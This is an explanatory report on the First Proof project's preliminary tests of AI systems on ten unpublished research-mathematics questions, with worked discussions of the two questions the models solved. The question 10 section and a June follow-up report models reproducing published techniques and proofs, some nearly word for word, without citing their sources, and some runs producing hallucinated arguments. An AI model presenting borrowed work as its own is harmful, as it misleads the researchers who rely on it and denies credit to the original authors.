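# First Proof organizers' preliminary tests of leading AI systems

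## What is First Proof, and what did its organizers want to find out?

First Proof is a project by eleven mathematicians to find out whether AI systems can prove new results in research mathematics without human help. On 5 February 2026, the group published ten questions from its members' own unpublished work, along with encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions on any AI system before the group released the answers on 13 February. The organizers also ran their own trials on the strongest models then publicly available from OpenAI and Google. The models answered two of the ten questions correctly. The preliminary tests are these trials and an earlier round that the organizers used to pick the questions.

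The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage when dough ferments in one mass before the baker divides it into loaves. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used the name for what they regarded as a rehearsal. They wanted other people to work on the questions and report what happened, so that they could design a stricter test some months later. They declined to call the ten questions a benchmark, meaning a standard test for comparing AI systems, because ten is too few and they had not fixed a grading scheme.

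### The organizers and their reasons

The eleven are Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford), Andrew Blumberg (Columbia), Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London), Joe Kileel and Rachel Ward (University of Texas at Austin), Tamara Kolda (the consultancy MathSci.ai), Paul Nelson (Aarhus), Daniel Spielman (Yale), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Shmuel Weinberger (Chicago) and Lauren Williams (Harvard). In 2014 Hairer won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Kolda says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that Abouzaid, Srivastava, Ward and Williams led the project. Everyone but Ward contributed one question.

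Abouzaid started First Proof. Mathematicians are sometimes offered about $5,000 a problem to write questions for the tests that AI companies use, and in April 2025 he turned down one of these invitations. He thought there should be a broader, independent and public effort, he told the New York Times in an interview that The Star reprinted as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*. In early December 2025, the organizers met at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley to assemble questions.

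In Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule*, he complained that many celebrated demonstrations of AI in mathematics did not match his experience as a mathematician. Companies favoured results that a computer could score automatically, and they often recast research questions to fit. Much of the evidence also came from parties with a stake in it. Spielman similarly says in Howlett (2026), *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, that nearly all the papers about people using language models come from the companies that make the models, and that the result looks like "a bit of an advertisement".

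As of February, the organizers had taken no funding to design or run the project, though the Simons Institute had hosted the December meeting. None of them had worked or consulted for an AI company during the project. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) discloses that by June, when a second batch needed some thirty referees, the project had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

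The organizers had no commercial interest, but they did have expectations. Hairer told the Harvard Gazette that the group wanted to push back on the story that mathematics "has been solved", and he called the idea of AI replacing mathematicians "complete nonsense" as of now. Blumberg described a more neutral aim in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026). He wanted to understand honestly what these systems can do and had no wish to prove that machines will never supplant people. Abouzaid said in Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) that he wanted to be able to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years. These attitudes matter a little more than usual because the people who wrote the questions also judged the models' answers.

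### Proofs, lemmas and earlier tests

A proof in a research paper is an argument that goes from definitions and established results to a stated conclusion by steps another specialist can check. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem, and it seldom appears as its own paper. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, compares lemmas to the mini problems one might give a talented graduate student, and reports that Abouzaid wants lemmas that take some originality, not just a mash-up of standard techniques.

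Spielman's question, number 6, shows what the questions are like. A graph is a set V of vertices with edges between some pairs of them. If each vertex s is given a number x_s, each edge between vertices s and t adds (x_s − x_t)² to a total. A set S of vertices is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the edges with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. (In matrix terms, εL − L_S is positive semidefinite, where L and L_S are the Laplacian matrices of the whole graph and of the part inside S.) Is there a constant c > 0 such that every graph, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set of at least cε|V| vertices?

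In a complete graph, where every pair of vertices has an edge, a set of two or more vertices is ε-light exactly when it contains at most a fraction ε of the graph's vertices, so no guarantee much stronger than the one in the question could hold for all graphs. Confirming the claim on a million examples would bring no one closer to a proof, which has to cover every graph. Spielman found his answer while working on a 2015 paper about solving linear systems, but left it out because the paper's main results did not need it.

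Contest problems test something different from research lemmas. AI systems had already done very well on contest problems. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-level score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an exam for school students. Examiners write such problems so that a gifted teenager can solve them within hours using a known set of methods. A research lemma arises in someone's unfinished argument, and proving it may require a technique from a narrow specialist literature or one that nobody has written down.

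FrontierMath is closer to research in difficulty, with several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. Each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program can mark it. But a system may find the right answer by working out small cases and spotting a pattern, and it will be marked correct whether or not it could justify the result. Abouzaid and colleagues also point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, and that automatic marking makes such problems suitable for training models as well as testing them.

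Eight of the ten First Proof questions are phrased as yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about four of them right, so nearly all the information is in the proof. Among other tests, IMProofBench also requires proofs but keeps its questions private, while RealMath draws public questions from recent papers but includes only those with short answers.

### Contamination

Contamination means that an answer, or much of one, is in a model's training data or in pages the model can find, so a question meant to test proving tests retrieval instead. With current systems, retrieval is hard to distinguish from proving because a model can find an old result and rewrite it in the question's notation. Such cases had already caused embarrassment. Howlett notes that a recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

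The organizers used questions from their own research that they had already answered but whose answers they had not yet posted online. Models therefore couldn't look up the proofs, and the organizers knew that each question had an answer and roughly how hard it was. The organizers could also let models search the web, as a mathematician using them would.

This hides the finished proof, but a related theorem, or the same theorem in a simpler setting, may well be in print. Kolda told The Star that she wanted to learn how far a system can get beyond such material. The remedy relies on authors knowing everything online that bears on their own questions, and Howlett reports that relevant material had been available for questions 1 and 9. The supply of questions is also limited, since a question cannot be reused after publication and a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones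 in a year.

The proofs had to be about five pages or less because, Abouzaid explained, companies cap the length of a single reply, as quality falls off beyond a certain point. The group also avoided questions that depend on a picture, since the systems were notoriously bad at visual reasoning. Both choices favoured the models. The organizers describe the questions as a sample from the "true distribution" of what mathematicians are working on, which is hard to accept without qualification when problems that need long proofs or pictures were left out. Abouzaid and colleagues concede that the sample is also unrepresentative in importance, since many of the ten questions would not merit publication alone and most come from larger works whose main results they judged to be out of reach for current systems.

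### The part of research under test

The organizers divide mathematical research into three stages: choosing the questions to guide a field, building a framework of definitions and theory for attacking them, and proving well-posed statements within that framework. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman proved it, but only after Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a dynamics that describes how such objects change. Williams loosely compares this to laboratory science, where someone must come up with the big question and design an experiment before anyone can perform it and analyse the results.

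First Proof tests only the proving of well-posed statements. Williams's reason is that an answer to a small, definite question can be checked, whereas a proposed framework or a new research direction is much harder to grade. In June the organizers still had no concrete proposal for measuring these other parts of research. So even a system that answered all ten questions would have done so only after a person had found the right statements, separated them from larger arguments (which the organizers say took significant effort), and established that they have short proofs. Still, a model that reliably proved lemmas could save mathematicians a good deal of time.

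### The ten questions

The statements below are paraphrases and leave out most of the technical conditions.

| No. | Question author | Field | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Stochastic analysis | The Φ⁴₃ measure is a random field from quantum field theory. Does shifting it by a smooth function preserve which events have probability zero? |
| 2 | Paul Nelson | Representation theory | Can one function, fixed in advance, make a certain integral finite and nonzero for every representation of a smaller matrix group, given a suitable partner function each time? |
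| 3 | Lauren Williams | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a random process whose long-run probabilities are ratios of certain polynomials, but whose rules do not refer to those polynomials? |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Real-rooted polynomials | Does an analogue of Stam's inequality, a classical result about sums of random variables, hold for a way of combining two polynomials? |
| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Algebraic topology | Define a generalized "slice filtration", which sorts objects with symmetry into levels, and prove a test for an object's level using its fixed points. |
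| 6 | Daniel Spielman | Spectral graph theory | Does every graph have an ε-light set containing at least a fixed multiple of ε\|V\| vertices? |
| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Lattices in Lie groups | Can a certain kind of symmetry group with an element of order two be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point? |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry | Take a surface of flat Lagrangian faces in four-dimensional space, with four faces at every corner. Does it always have a smoothing that stays Lagrangian? |
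| 9 | Joe Kileel | Tensor analysis | Are there polynomial equations that detect when the scaling factors on a family of tensors come from just four vectors? |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Numerical linear algebra | How can an iterative method efficiently solve a large linear system that arises when fitting a tensor with missing entries? |

### What counted as a solution

The organizers wanted to know what an AI system could do without an expert's help. Their rules barred human mathematical input and prodding. In Howlett, Williams asked how anyone can judge how much of a result is human and how much is AI once people take part.

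A solution also had to meet the mathematical literature's standards of rigor and scholarship. In practice, this means that it must give a complete argument, including at the hard step, and credit borrowed ideas. Any papers it cites must exist and contain what the argument takes from them. For example, Hairer says in his comments on question 1 that an author may not assume a result that an unpublished note only states with a very rough sketch of proof.

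Graders can't apply such a standard with an answer key, because a statement may have several proofs, or a false one several counterexamples. An expert has to read every attempt. In the preliminary tests, that expert was the organizer who had contributed the question and knew its answer. The February paper gave no rule for weighing a sound proof against missing citations. For the second batch, the organizers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should rank no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations.

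## How were the tests run?

The organizers tested AI systems in two phases. They first tried roughly 20 candidate questions over a few weeks and chose ten. Then, on 4 and 5 February 2026, they gave those ten questions to two models, using two fixed prompts.

Most accounts merge the phases. The Harvard Gazette refers only to "preliminary tests" with two models, and the United Nations University (UNU) describes a single strict one-shot protocol. The organizers have not always kept the phases separate either. In their June comparison of the first two batches, Abouzaid and colleagues say they used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think when selecting the February questions, but the original paper gives a different list for that stage.

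| | Selection tests | February runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A few weeks, exact dates not given | 4 and 5 February 2026 |
| Questions | Roughly 20 candidates | The ten published questions |
| Google model | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Deep Think |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.1 Pro, then GPT-5.2 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro (the same model as GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Prompts | Not given | Two fixed prompts |

### The selection tests

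The organizers began with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 Pro and switched to GPT-5.2 Pro when it became available. They tested about twice as many questions as they needed. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that they wanted to probe the "boundary" between what the models can and cannot solve. They have not reported where they found this boundary, and they give no figures for how the models did on the questions they left out.

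A question had to meet four conditions to be among the final ten:

1. Using the AI system had not turned up an earlier answer that the question's authors did not know about.
2. A one-page statement was enough for the systems to "understand" the question, meaning that a system could restate it in its own terms before starting to answer.
3. The authors of the question agreed to release a human proof of the required length by the required date.
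4. No organizer contributed more than one question.

None of these conditions depends on whether a model solved the question. The fourth probably ruled out many of the candidates. If all 20 came from the eleven organizers, at most eleven could meet it, so about nine had to be dropped however well the models did. But an organizer with two good candidates still had to choose one, and the paper gives no rule for choosing. Someone who had just watched a model solve one might well have preferred the other, which would make the final ten harder for models than the original 20.

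Under the first condition, the models served as a literature search, but a fairly loose one, because it ruled out only answers the authors did not know about. Hairer's question stayed in even though he had once posted a sketch of the proof on his homepage.

The organizers (Abouzaid and colleagues) screened problems more strictly for the second batch. They wanted high confidence that neither a standard approach nor a nearby published proof would settle a problem. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another, at its author's request, after a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. The organizers reported that the models they used for screening solved none of the ten remaining problems. They made no such statement about the first batch.

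Early testing also led to changes in the wording of at least one question. In the New York Times interview that The Star reprinted, Kolda said that in her preliminary results, the AI was confused about her problem, ignored key information and was not even consistent. She then revised the statement and added more explicit instructions "to try to give the AI a better chance", and was still waiting for the final results when interviewed. The published version of her problem, question 10, ends with instructions to explain the choice of preconditioner (a device that speeds up an iterative solver), explain how to compute the matrix-vector products, analyse the complexity, and avoid any computation that scales with the full size of the tensor.

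This was sensible, since a badly worded question tests very little. But the models made their single attempt at question 10 in February after its author had seen how models misread an earlier draft. A mathematician typing in a new lemma for the first time would not have that advantage.

### The February runs

For the February runs, the organizers used the public models they considered best. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends more computation on each query than the standard model. The dates of the runs are useful because the model behind a product name can change. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried the same ten questions on Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. Their paper, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, distinguishes between a January and a February 2026 base model for Gemini. Kolda calls the Google system in the organizers' tests "Gemini Deep Research",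 which is a separate product that compiles reports from web sources. This is probably a slip, since the organizers' joint papers consistently name Deep Think.

The two prompts were nearly the same. In both, the organizers told the model that the question was research-level and had an answer. They asked it to do its best to give a complete answer that met the mathematical literature's standards of rigor and scholarship. They also asked for the answer as a LaTeX document (the format mathematicians use for papers) that would compile without errors.

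The two prompts differed in how they treated web search. In the first, the organizers warned that the answer might not appear on the internet and left the model free to search. In the second, they dropped the warning and told the model to reason its way to the answer without using web search. They labelled this prompt "Internet Discouraged", aptly, since they do not report disabling the search tool. The instruction also could not stop a model from drawing on papers in its training data. The second prompt therefore tested what a model would do when told not to look things up, rather than what it would do without access to the literature.

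Telling a model that the question has an answer gives it an advantage over mathematicians working on a new lemma, who don't know whether it has a short proof, or any proof. Feng and colleagues note that Weinberger had described question 7 as an open problem in a book, so a model that recognized it might otherwise have replied that nobody knew the answer.

The organizers may also have hurt the models' performance by not telling them what to do if they could not find a proof, since a request for a complete answer can encourage a model to produce one anyway. Aletheia, by contrast, had the option of returning no solution, and did so on four of the ten questions.

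The organizers' FAQ required citations to give precise statement numbers and to point to peer-reviewed articles or preprints, but neither February prompt includes this rule, except so far as "scholarship" implies it. Feng and colleagues copied the rule into the prompt they used to check Aletheia's answers, and many of those answers still failed to meet it. A fuller prompt might therefore not have fixed the citations in the organizers' runs, but the models in those runs had less guidance.

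### The one-shot rule

For each query in the February runs, the model received the prompt and the question, and its single response counted as its answer. Abouzaid and colleagues say they wanted to follow a clear protocol, so they chose not to interact with the systems or "even re-run the queries". They expected that they could have gotten better answers by going back and forth with the systems.

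The ban on interaction follows from the project's rule against human mathematical input, a rule that can be hard to apply. Feng and colleagues describe a reviewer who asks the AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI's elaboration makes the argument rigorous. They think this might still count as autonomous if observers could read the whole transcript and agreed that the reviewer had supplied no mathematical ideas. They also point out that, with questions this hard, only an expert would know which point to ask about. The one-shot rule meant that the organizers did not have to settle such cases.

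The February runs provide little evidence about how useful the systems are to a mathematician, who would naturally ask a follow-up question. This limits what the tests cover but isn't a flaw in them, because the organizers had chosen to study what a system can do alone.

The ban on re-running queries needs a different justification, because repeating a query word for word adds no human mathematics. Repetition does give the system more chances to succeed, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. On a question near the limit of its ability, one run may succeed where the next fails. If a person then picks the best answer, the system has benefited from that person's judgment. Feng and colleagues read the First Proof rules as permitting this selection, but they call the advantage "potentially huge" and think it has little to do with the ability under test.

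The organizers also made this kind of selection themselves. With two models and two prompts, each question should have received four answers, and the paper comments on the best ones. The two questions counted as solved are therefore those with at least one answer that held up. The chance that a single query would succeed was lower than this count implies. On question 9, for instance, Kileel accepted the best answer but found that some of the others were wrong.

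### Judging the answers

Each question author judged the answers to their own question, and the paper contains no second opinions. There is also no sign that the organizers hid which model wrote each answer. For the second batch, two or three outside referees read each solution, which was labeled with an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger instead of the system's name.

The February comments include no grades. In the discussion-paper version of *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) say they hoped to help readers with the right expertise assess AI responses. The public experiment was still under way and many outside attempts would soon need checking, so notes on the most promising answers were more useful for this purpose than scores.

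Some of the comments are stronger evidence than others. Weinberger gives a counterexample to a specific lemma in the answers to question 7, and any reader with the background can check it. On question 6, Spielman writes that Gemini's explanation of how to finish its proof was very vague, and that it seems unlikely to him that the approach can work. The missing argument is enough to reject the answer as it stands. Whether someone could repair the proof is a matter of judgment, though Spielman is a leading expert on the subject and may well be right.

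### Data retention

Every query to a commercial model puts the question on a company's servers. To limit the risk, the organizers switched off the option that lets the companies use chats to train and improve their models. Abouzaid and colleagues report that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. According to their reading of the terms of service, OpenAI may keep a chat longer after removing identifying details and unlinking it from the user, and Google may keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them.

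The February runs revealed almost nothing, because the questions became public on 5 February. The selection tests were riskier, since they put candidate questions on the companies' servers before the release. Even then, a plain query would have revealed only the question and the model's attempt at it, and the organizers say they took care to keep their answers private. There is no evidence that either company used the chats, but the organizers had only the settings and the terms of service to rely on.

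The organizers tightened the rules for the second batch. Between 23 and 30 April 2026, the problem authors ran their preliminary tests through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models, under terms that barred the companies from retaining any data. The authors also agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system outside such an arrangement. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that this kept them from screening problems with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms, although it was one of the four systems they later tested.

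### Gaps in the record

The organizers write that they did not re-run queries, but their comments refer to several attempts at the same question. Nelson describes what happened "in some attempts" at question 2 and picks out the best of the "trial runs". Blumberg reports that "a number of LLM runs" on question 5 produced serious hallucinations.

Part of the explanation may be that every question had four runs, counting each combination of model and prompt as one, even without repeated queries. This fits most of the comments, but fits less easily with those on question 3, where Williams describes a best solution, a variant that the models "sometimes" gave, and "another common response" of a different kind. She may also have been drawing on the selection tests. The abstract of the discussion paper is consistent with this, since Abouzaid and colleagues refer to the best responses from their experiments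 before the release, without limiting those experiments to two days in February.

The paper has no table of runs by model and prompt. The only count comes from an unsigned blog post, alteredchain's *FirstProof*, which gives a total of 39 response files. That number is plausible, because two models, two prompts and ten questions would give 40, and it would mean that the organizers ran almost every combination exactly once. The post does not explain the missing file.

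The comments cannot replace the table because only Srivastava's, on question 4, identifies both the model and the prompt behind an answer. Kileel calls the best answer to question 9 "NoInternet-040226", which looks like a file name recording the second prompt and the date 4 February 2026, but he does not name the model. Weinberger and Abouzaid distinguish only between prompts, and Spielman only between models. Readers therefore cannot tell from the comments whether web search helped the models or which of the two systems did better overall.

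The organizers submitted the first version of their paper at 01:37 UTC on 5 February, when it was still the afternoon of 4 February in California. In it they already stated that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions". The February runs continued into 5 February, so unless the last of them took place in Europe shortly after midnight, the organizers reached this verdict before the runs were complete. They must have relied at least partly on earlier tests.

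The wording of the first version fits this. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they had tested "many of our ten questions", not all of them, on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The evidence on GPT-5.2 Pro could have come from the selection tests. They don't list Deep Think among the models used in that phase, so the evidence on it must come from runs already finished on 4 February or from tests they don't describe. The statement about not re-running queries was also in the first version, so it may describe the tests up to that point, or a plan for the remaining ones, more accurately than all the tests behind the later comments.

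Some of the models' answers are public. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, took the raw text of eight flawed proofs from the official First Proof repository to test an automatic proof checker. The question authors also seem to have expected readers to have the answers, since they refer to errors by lemma and step number. In a one-shot query, the prompt and answer are the whole visible exchange, so these files are close to transcripts. They may not include the model's reasoning or a list of the pages it consulted, which would help distinguish a new proof from a borrowed one. In June, the organizers released logs for the second batch along with the solutions. Comparable files for the first batch's selection tests do not seem to be public.

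Repeating the tests would not recover the missing details, because the human proofs have been online since 13 February and a newer model may have seen them in training or may find them in a search. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof. In a separate check, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly sorted all 21 proofs in Sun's collection into valid and flawed when asked only to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspected that the model's training data included First Proof material from the internet.

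## Which questions did the models answer correctly?

The models answered questions 9 and 10 correctly. On question 5 they found the right statement but did not properly prove it. Abouzaid gave the total as two in a Harvard Gazette interview before the organizers released their own answers. Kolda gives the same total, and Howlett reported on 14 February that the two were questions 9 and 10. The organizers' paper does not give a total, but its comments are consistent with two. Kileel calls the best answer to question 9 "essentially correct", Kolda calls the best answer to question 10 correct, and no other question author accepts a complete answer.

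### Question 10: fitting a table with missing entries

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of directions, such as measurements by patient, chemical and time. A common way to summarize a three-way tensor is to approximate each entry T(i, j, k) by a sum of r products, a₁(i)b₁(j)c₁(k) + … + aᵣ(i)bᵣ(j)cᵣ(k). This is called a CP decomposition of rank r, and it uses far fewer numbers than the full table.

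Kolda's question adds two complications. First, one direction, such as time, is continuous, so its factors should be smooth functions rather than arbitrary lists of numbers. *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS* (2024) writes these factors as KW, where K is a fixed n × n "kernel" matrix computed from pairs of sample points, and W is an n × r matrix of unknown weights. Second, most of the table is missing, with only q entries observed.

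The usual approach is to solve for one direction's factors at a time while holding the others fixed. For the continuous direction, this means choosing W to fit the q observed entries, with a penalty of strength λ that keeps the functions smooth. Setting the gradient to zero gives a linear system:

(FᵀF + λ(I ⊗ K)) vec(W) = vec(KB)

The vector vec(W) lists the nr unknown weights, and B comes from the data and the fixed factors. F has a row for each observed entry and a column for each unknown. Suppose an observed entry is at position i in the continuous direction and position m in the others combined. Its row in F then contains every product of a number from row i of K with a number from row m of Z, a matrix built from the fixed factors. (The symbol ⊗, the Kronecker product, denotes this multiplication of everything by everything.)

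A standard direct solver eliminates the unknowns one by one. With nr unknowns, each elimination changes up to nr equations of length nr, so the total work grows as (nr)³ = n³r³. Computing the matrix beforehand takes about another qn²r² operations.

The conjugate gradient method avoids both problems. It starts from a guess and improves it in steps, each of which requires only the product of the system matrix with a vector, not the matrix itself. Kolda's preconditioner, a rough approximation of the matrix based on its diagonal, is easy to invert and reduces the number of steps. The remaining task is to compute each product efficiently, using only the observed entries.

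A tiny case shows how this works. Take n = 2, r = 1 and λ = 1, let K have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the first two rows of Z be the single numbers 2 and 3. Suppose that three entries are observed, at positions (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Written out in full, F has rows (4, 2), (6, 3) and (2, 4), and the system matrix has rows (58, 35) and (35, 31). Multiplying that matrix by the vector x = (3, 1) gives (209, 136). The same result comes out without ever forming F or the system matrix:

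1. Multiply x by K, which gives (7, 5).
2. For each observed entry, take the number for its row and multiply it by the matching number from Z. This gives 7 × 2 = 14, 7 × 3 = 21 and 5 × 2 = 10.
3. Multiply these by the same numbers from Z again and add them up within each row, which gives 14 × 2 + 21 × 3 = 91 and 10 × 2 = 20.
4. Multiply (91, 20) by K, which gives (202, 131).
5. Add the penalty term λKx = (7, 5), which gives (209, 136).

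Kolda's own solution, written with Johannes Brust, also avoids forming F, but it repeats work in the first and last multiplications. For each observed entry, it multiplies a row of the transformed kernel matrix by the current vector, even when many observed entries share the same row. In the small example, it would compute the 7 twice. Each entry takes about nr operations, so a product takes about qnr. Computing the shared part once takes n²r operations, after which each observed entry needs only about r more, for a total of about n²r + qr.

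The difference is large at realistic sizes. The figures below ignore constant factors and are for a 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 tensor with 100,000 observed entries and rank 10.

| Task | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Form the matrix for a direct solver | qn²r² | 10,000 billion |
| Solve the system directly | n³r³ | 1,000 billion |
| One product, as in Kolda's solution | qnr | 1 billion |
| One product, with the shared part computed once | n²r + qr | 11 million |

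Kolda's solution was already far better than a direct solver. If the method needed 50 steps, the products in her solution would take about 50 billion operations in total, while the improved products would take about 550 million, or about 90 times fewer.

The human solution also contains a slip at this point. One of its lemmas gives the operation count for the first half of the product as q(r + n), but the lemma's formula multiplies a q × n matrix by an n × r matrix, which takes qnr operations. The table of operation counts later in the solution uses the correct figure.

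Abouzaid and colleagues report that Kolda judged the best answer correct and better than hers because it lowered the computational complexity. She had not seen its main insight, though she found it obvious in hindsight. Her solution also transforms the system using the eigenvectors of K, which may make the system better behaved numerically. The model left out this step, but Kolda did not think the question required it. According to her later account, both systems solved the problem.

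The question's wording helped the models a good deal. It named the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, so they did not have to choose an approach, and Kolda had reworded it after early answers were confused. The models contributed a fast way to carry out the central step. That is still a real contribution, since an expert on tensor computations had worked on the same step and missed the faster way.

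### The missing citation

The two systems' answers were so similar that Kolda suspected a common source, since independent attempts at an open-ended question would normally differ. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* (Airola and Pahikkala, 2016), which contains the main idea. She isn't sure it is the only source.

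The "vec trick" is an old identity for multiplying a vector by a Kronecker product without writing the product out. It replaces one large matrix multiplication with two small ones. Fast learning methods based on it required data for every possible pair. Airola and Pahikkala extended the trick to incomplete data and proved a bound on the computation required. For the dimensions of Kolda's problem, that bound is n²r + qr.

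Airola and Pahikkala's paper is about predicting links between two kinds of object, such as drugs and the proteins they act on, and does not use the language of tensor decomposition. The result was known in its own field. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) restates it as a theorem and credits them. A model trained on both literatures could therefore make a connection that a specialist in one of them had not made.

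Blumberg told Columbia News that mathematicians work deep inside one area, and that a tool able to point them to a field where their question is already well studied is a big opportunity for progress. On question 10, the models supplied the method but did not mention the field, so Kolda had to find the field herself. If she had not, she might have published someone else's technique as new or credited it to an AI system.

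She planned to borrow parts of the model's answer and attribute the ideas better. The research paper behind the question, *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions* (Brust and Kolda, 2026), gives the computation per step as rq + rn² + r²n, in place of the qnr in Brust and Kolda's February solution. Two of these terms are the ones the generalized vec trick would give, and the third is usually small. In the paper's experiments, which also cover complete tensors, the new methods were up to 500 times faster than the earlier direct ones.

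The organizers counted question 10 as solved, although the answer did not credit the source of its central idea and so lacked the scholarship the prompts had asked for. A journal would not accept such an omission, so the score of two is best read as a count of answers with sound mathematics.

The issue recurred in June. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three of the four systems in the second batch solved its second problem, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a similar problem. Several of the answers followed the wording of his earlier paper, in places line by line. They kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels for points, but never cited the paper. The organizers say that a person who submitted such an answer would have been flagged for plagiarism. Some of these systems included code meant to check citations, but it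 did not prevent the failure.

Kolda calls the models' inability to provide sources reliably a "killer" issue. In her experience, a model can often solve a problem whose solution is in its training data or on the web, even when the solution uses different terminology or has to be pieced together from several places. She thinks a model is more likely to succeed when the general approach is common in the literature. If so, the models will often be most useful on problems where someone else deserves credit for the ideas.

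### Question 9: equations that detect a hidden pattern

Question 9 comes from computer vision. A standard model of a camera is a 3 × 4 matrix that turns a point in space into a point in a picture. With four cameras, stacking one row from each matrix gives a 4 × 4 matrix. There are 81 ways to choose the rows, and the determinants of the resulting matrices form the cameras' quadrifocal tensor. This tensor encodes how the same points and lines appear in the four pictures. *QuadSync* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2026) uses such tensors to work out where all the cameras in a collection stood and which way they pointed.

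The problem is difficult because pictures determine each tensor only up to an unknown nonzero factor. The n cameras can fill the four places in n⁴ ways, allowing repeats, and each resulting tensor has its own factor λ_αβγδ, where α, β, γ and δ are the cameras in the four places. If λ_αβγδ = u_α v_β w_γ x_δ for four lists of n numbers, the factors are harmless because they amount to rescaling the camera matrices separately in each place. Other patterns of factors destroy the relationships between the tensors.

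Kileel asked whether polynomial equations can tell the two cases apart, by holding exactly when the factors have the harmless form. The same equations must work for any typical collection of at least five cameras, and their degree must not grow with the number of cameras. (The question ignores the case where all four cameras are the same, because the determinants are then all zero.)

The answer is yes. Kileel and the model both began by arranging all the tensors in one 3n × 3n × 3n × 3n table. They then flattened it into a matrix with 3n rows and 27n³ columns. For five cameras, this matrix is 15 × 3,375.

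The large matrix has rank at most four. A determinant depends linearly on each of its rows, so every column of the matrix is a combination of the four columns of the 3n × 4 matrix made by stacking all the cameras. A matrix has rank at most four exactly when all its 5 × 5 minors (the determinants of the squares formed by choosing five rows and five columns) are zero. The table can be flattened into a matrix in four ways, one for each direction, and the required equations set all the 5 × 5 minors of all four matrices to zero. Each equation has degree five, regardless of the number of cameras.

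One half of the proof is easy, because harmless factors multiply whole rows and columns of the flattened matrix by nonzero numbers, which leaves its rank unchanged. The two proofs differ in the hard half, which is to show that no other pattern of factors keeps the rank at four.

Kileel works directly with selected minors. He first rescales so that every factor with exactly three indices equal to 1 is itself 1. The first minor he chooses then works out as

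s · λ_α1β1 · (λ_α1β1 − λ_αα11)

where s depends only on the cameras. The minor has to be zero and the factors are not, so if s is also nonzero, the two factors in the bracket must be equal. To show that s is nonzero for typical cameras, Kileel has a computer evaluate one random example. One is enough because s is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is nonzero at a single point is nonzero almost everywhere. Repeating this with other minors, he finds a number c such that a factor equals c if two of its indices are 1, c² if one is, and c³ if none is. These values have the harmless form, with u = v = w = (1, c, …, c) and x = (1/c, 1, …, 1).

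The model's proof is more geometric. The four columns of the stacked camera matrix span a four-dimensional subspace of a 3n-dimensional space. This subspace is a point in the Grassmannian, the collection of all such subspaces. The model argued that, for typical cameras, multiplying each camera's rows by its own nonzero number leaves the subspace unchanged only if all these numbers are equal.

When the last three cameras are fixed and the first varies, the factors move the subspace. The whole matrix can keep rank four only if the factors move it to the same place for nearly every choice of the last three cameras. The factors for any two such choices can therefore differ only by an overall multiple, which separates the dependence on the first camera from the rest. The same reasoning applies to the other three directions. Some cases need extra care, such as when the last three cameras coincide.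 Kileel found the model's version of this step "somewhat fidgety" but accepted the answer as essentially correct.

In other runs, the models claimed that no such equations exist. Kileel thought they had become confused about the setup of the question partway through.

### How close was the published theorem?

*Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2024) deals with three cameras at a time, while question 9 deals with four. Howlett therefore overstated the overlap in writing that "a proof that was nearly identical to the ninth problem" turned out to exist already. The question's author already knew of the paper, having co-written it.

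Both results combine all the small tensors into one large one, show that its rank is low, and use the rank to recover the missing scales. But in the three-camera tensor, one camera plays a different role from the other two. The flattenings of that tensor have ranks 6, 4 and 4, and the rank of 6 comes from a different matrix, which has six columns. In the four-camera case, all the directions behave alike and have rank 4. When the cameras are in a line, the first rank of the three-camera tensor drops from 6 to 5, while Miao and colleagues show that the four-camera ranks stay at 4 unless all the cameras share a single centre.

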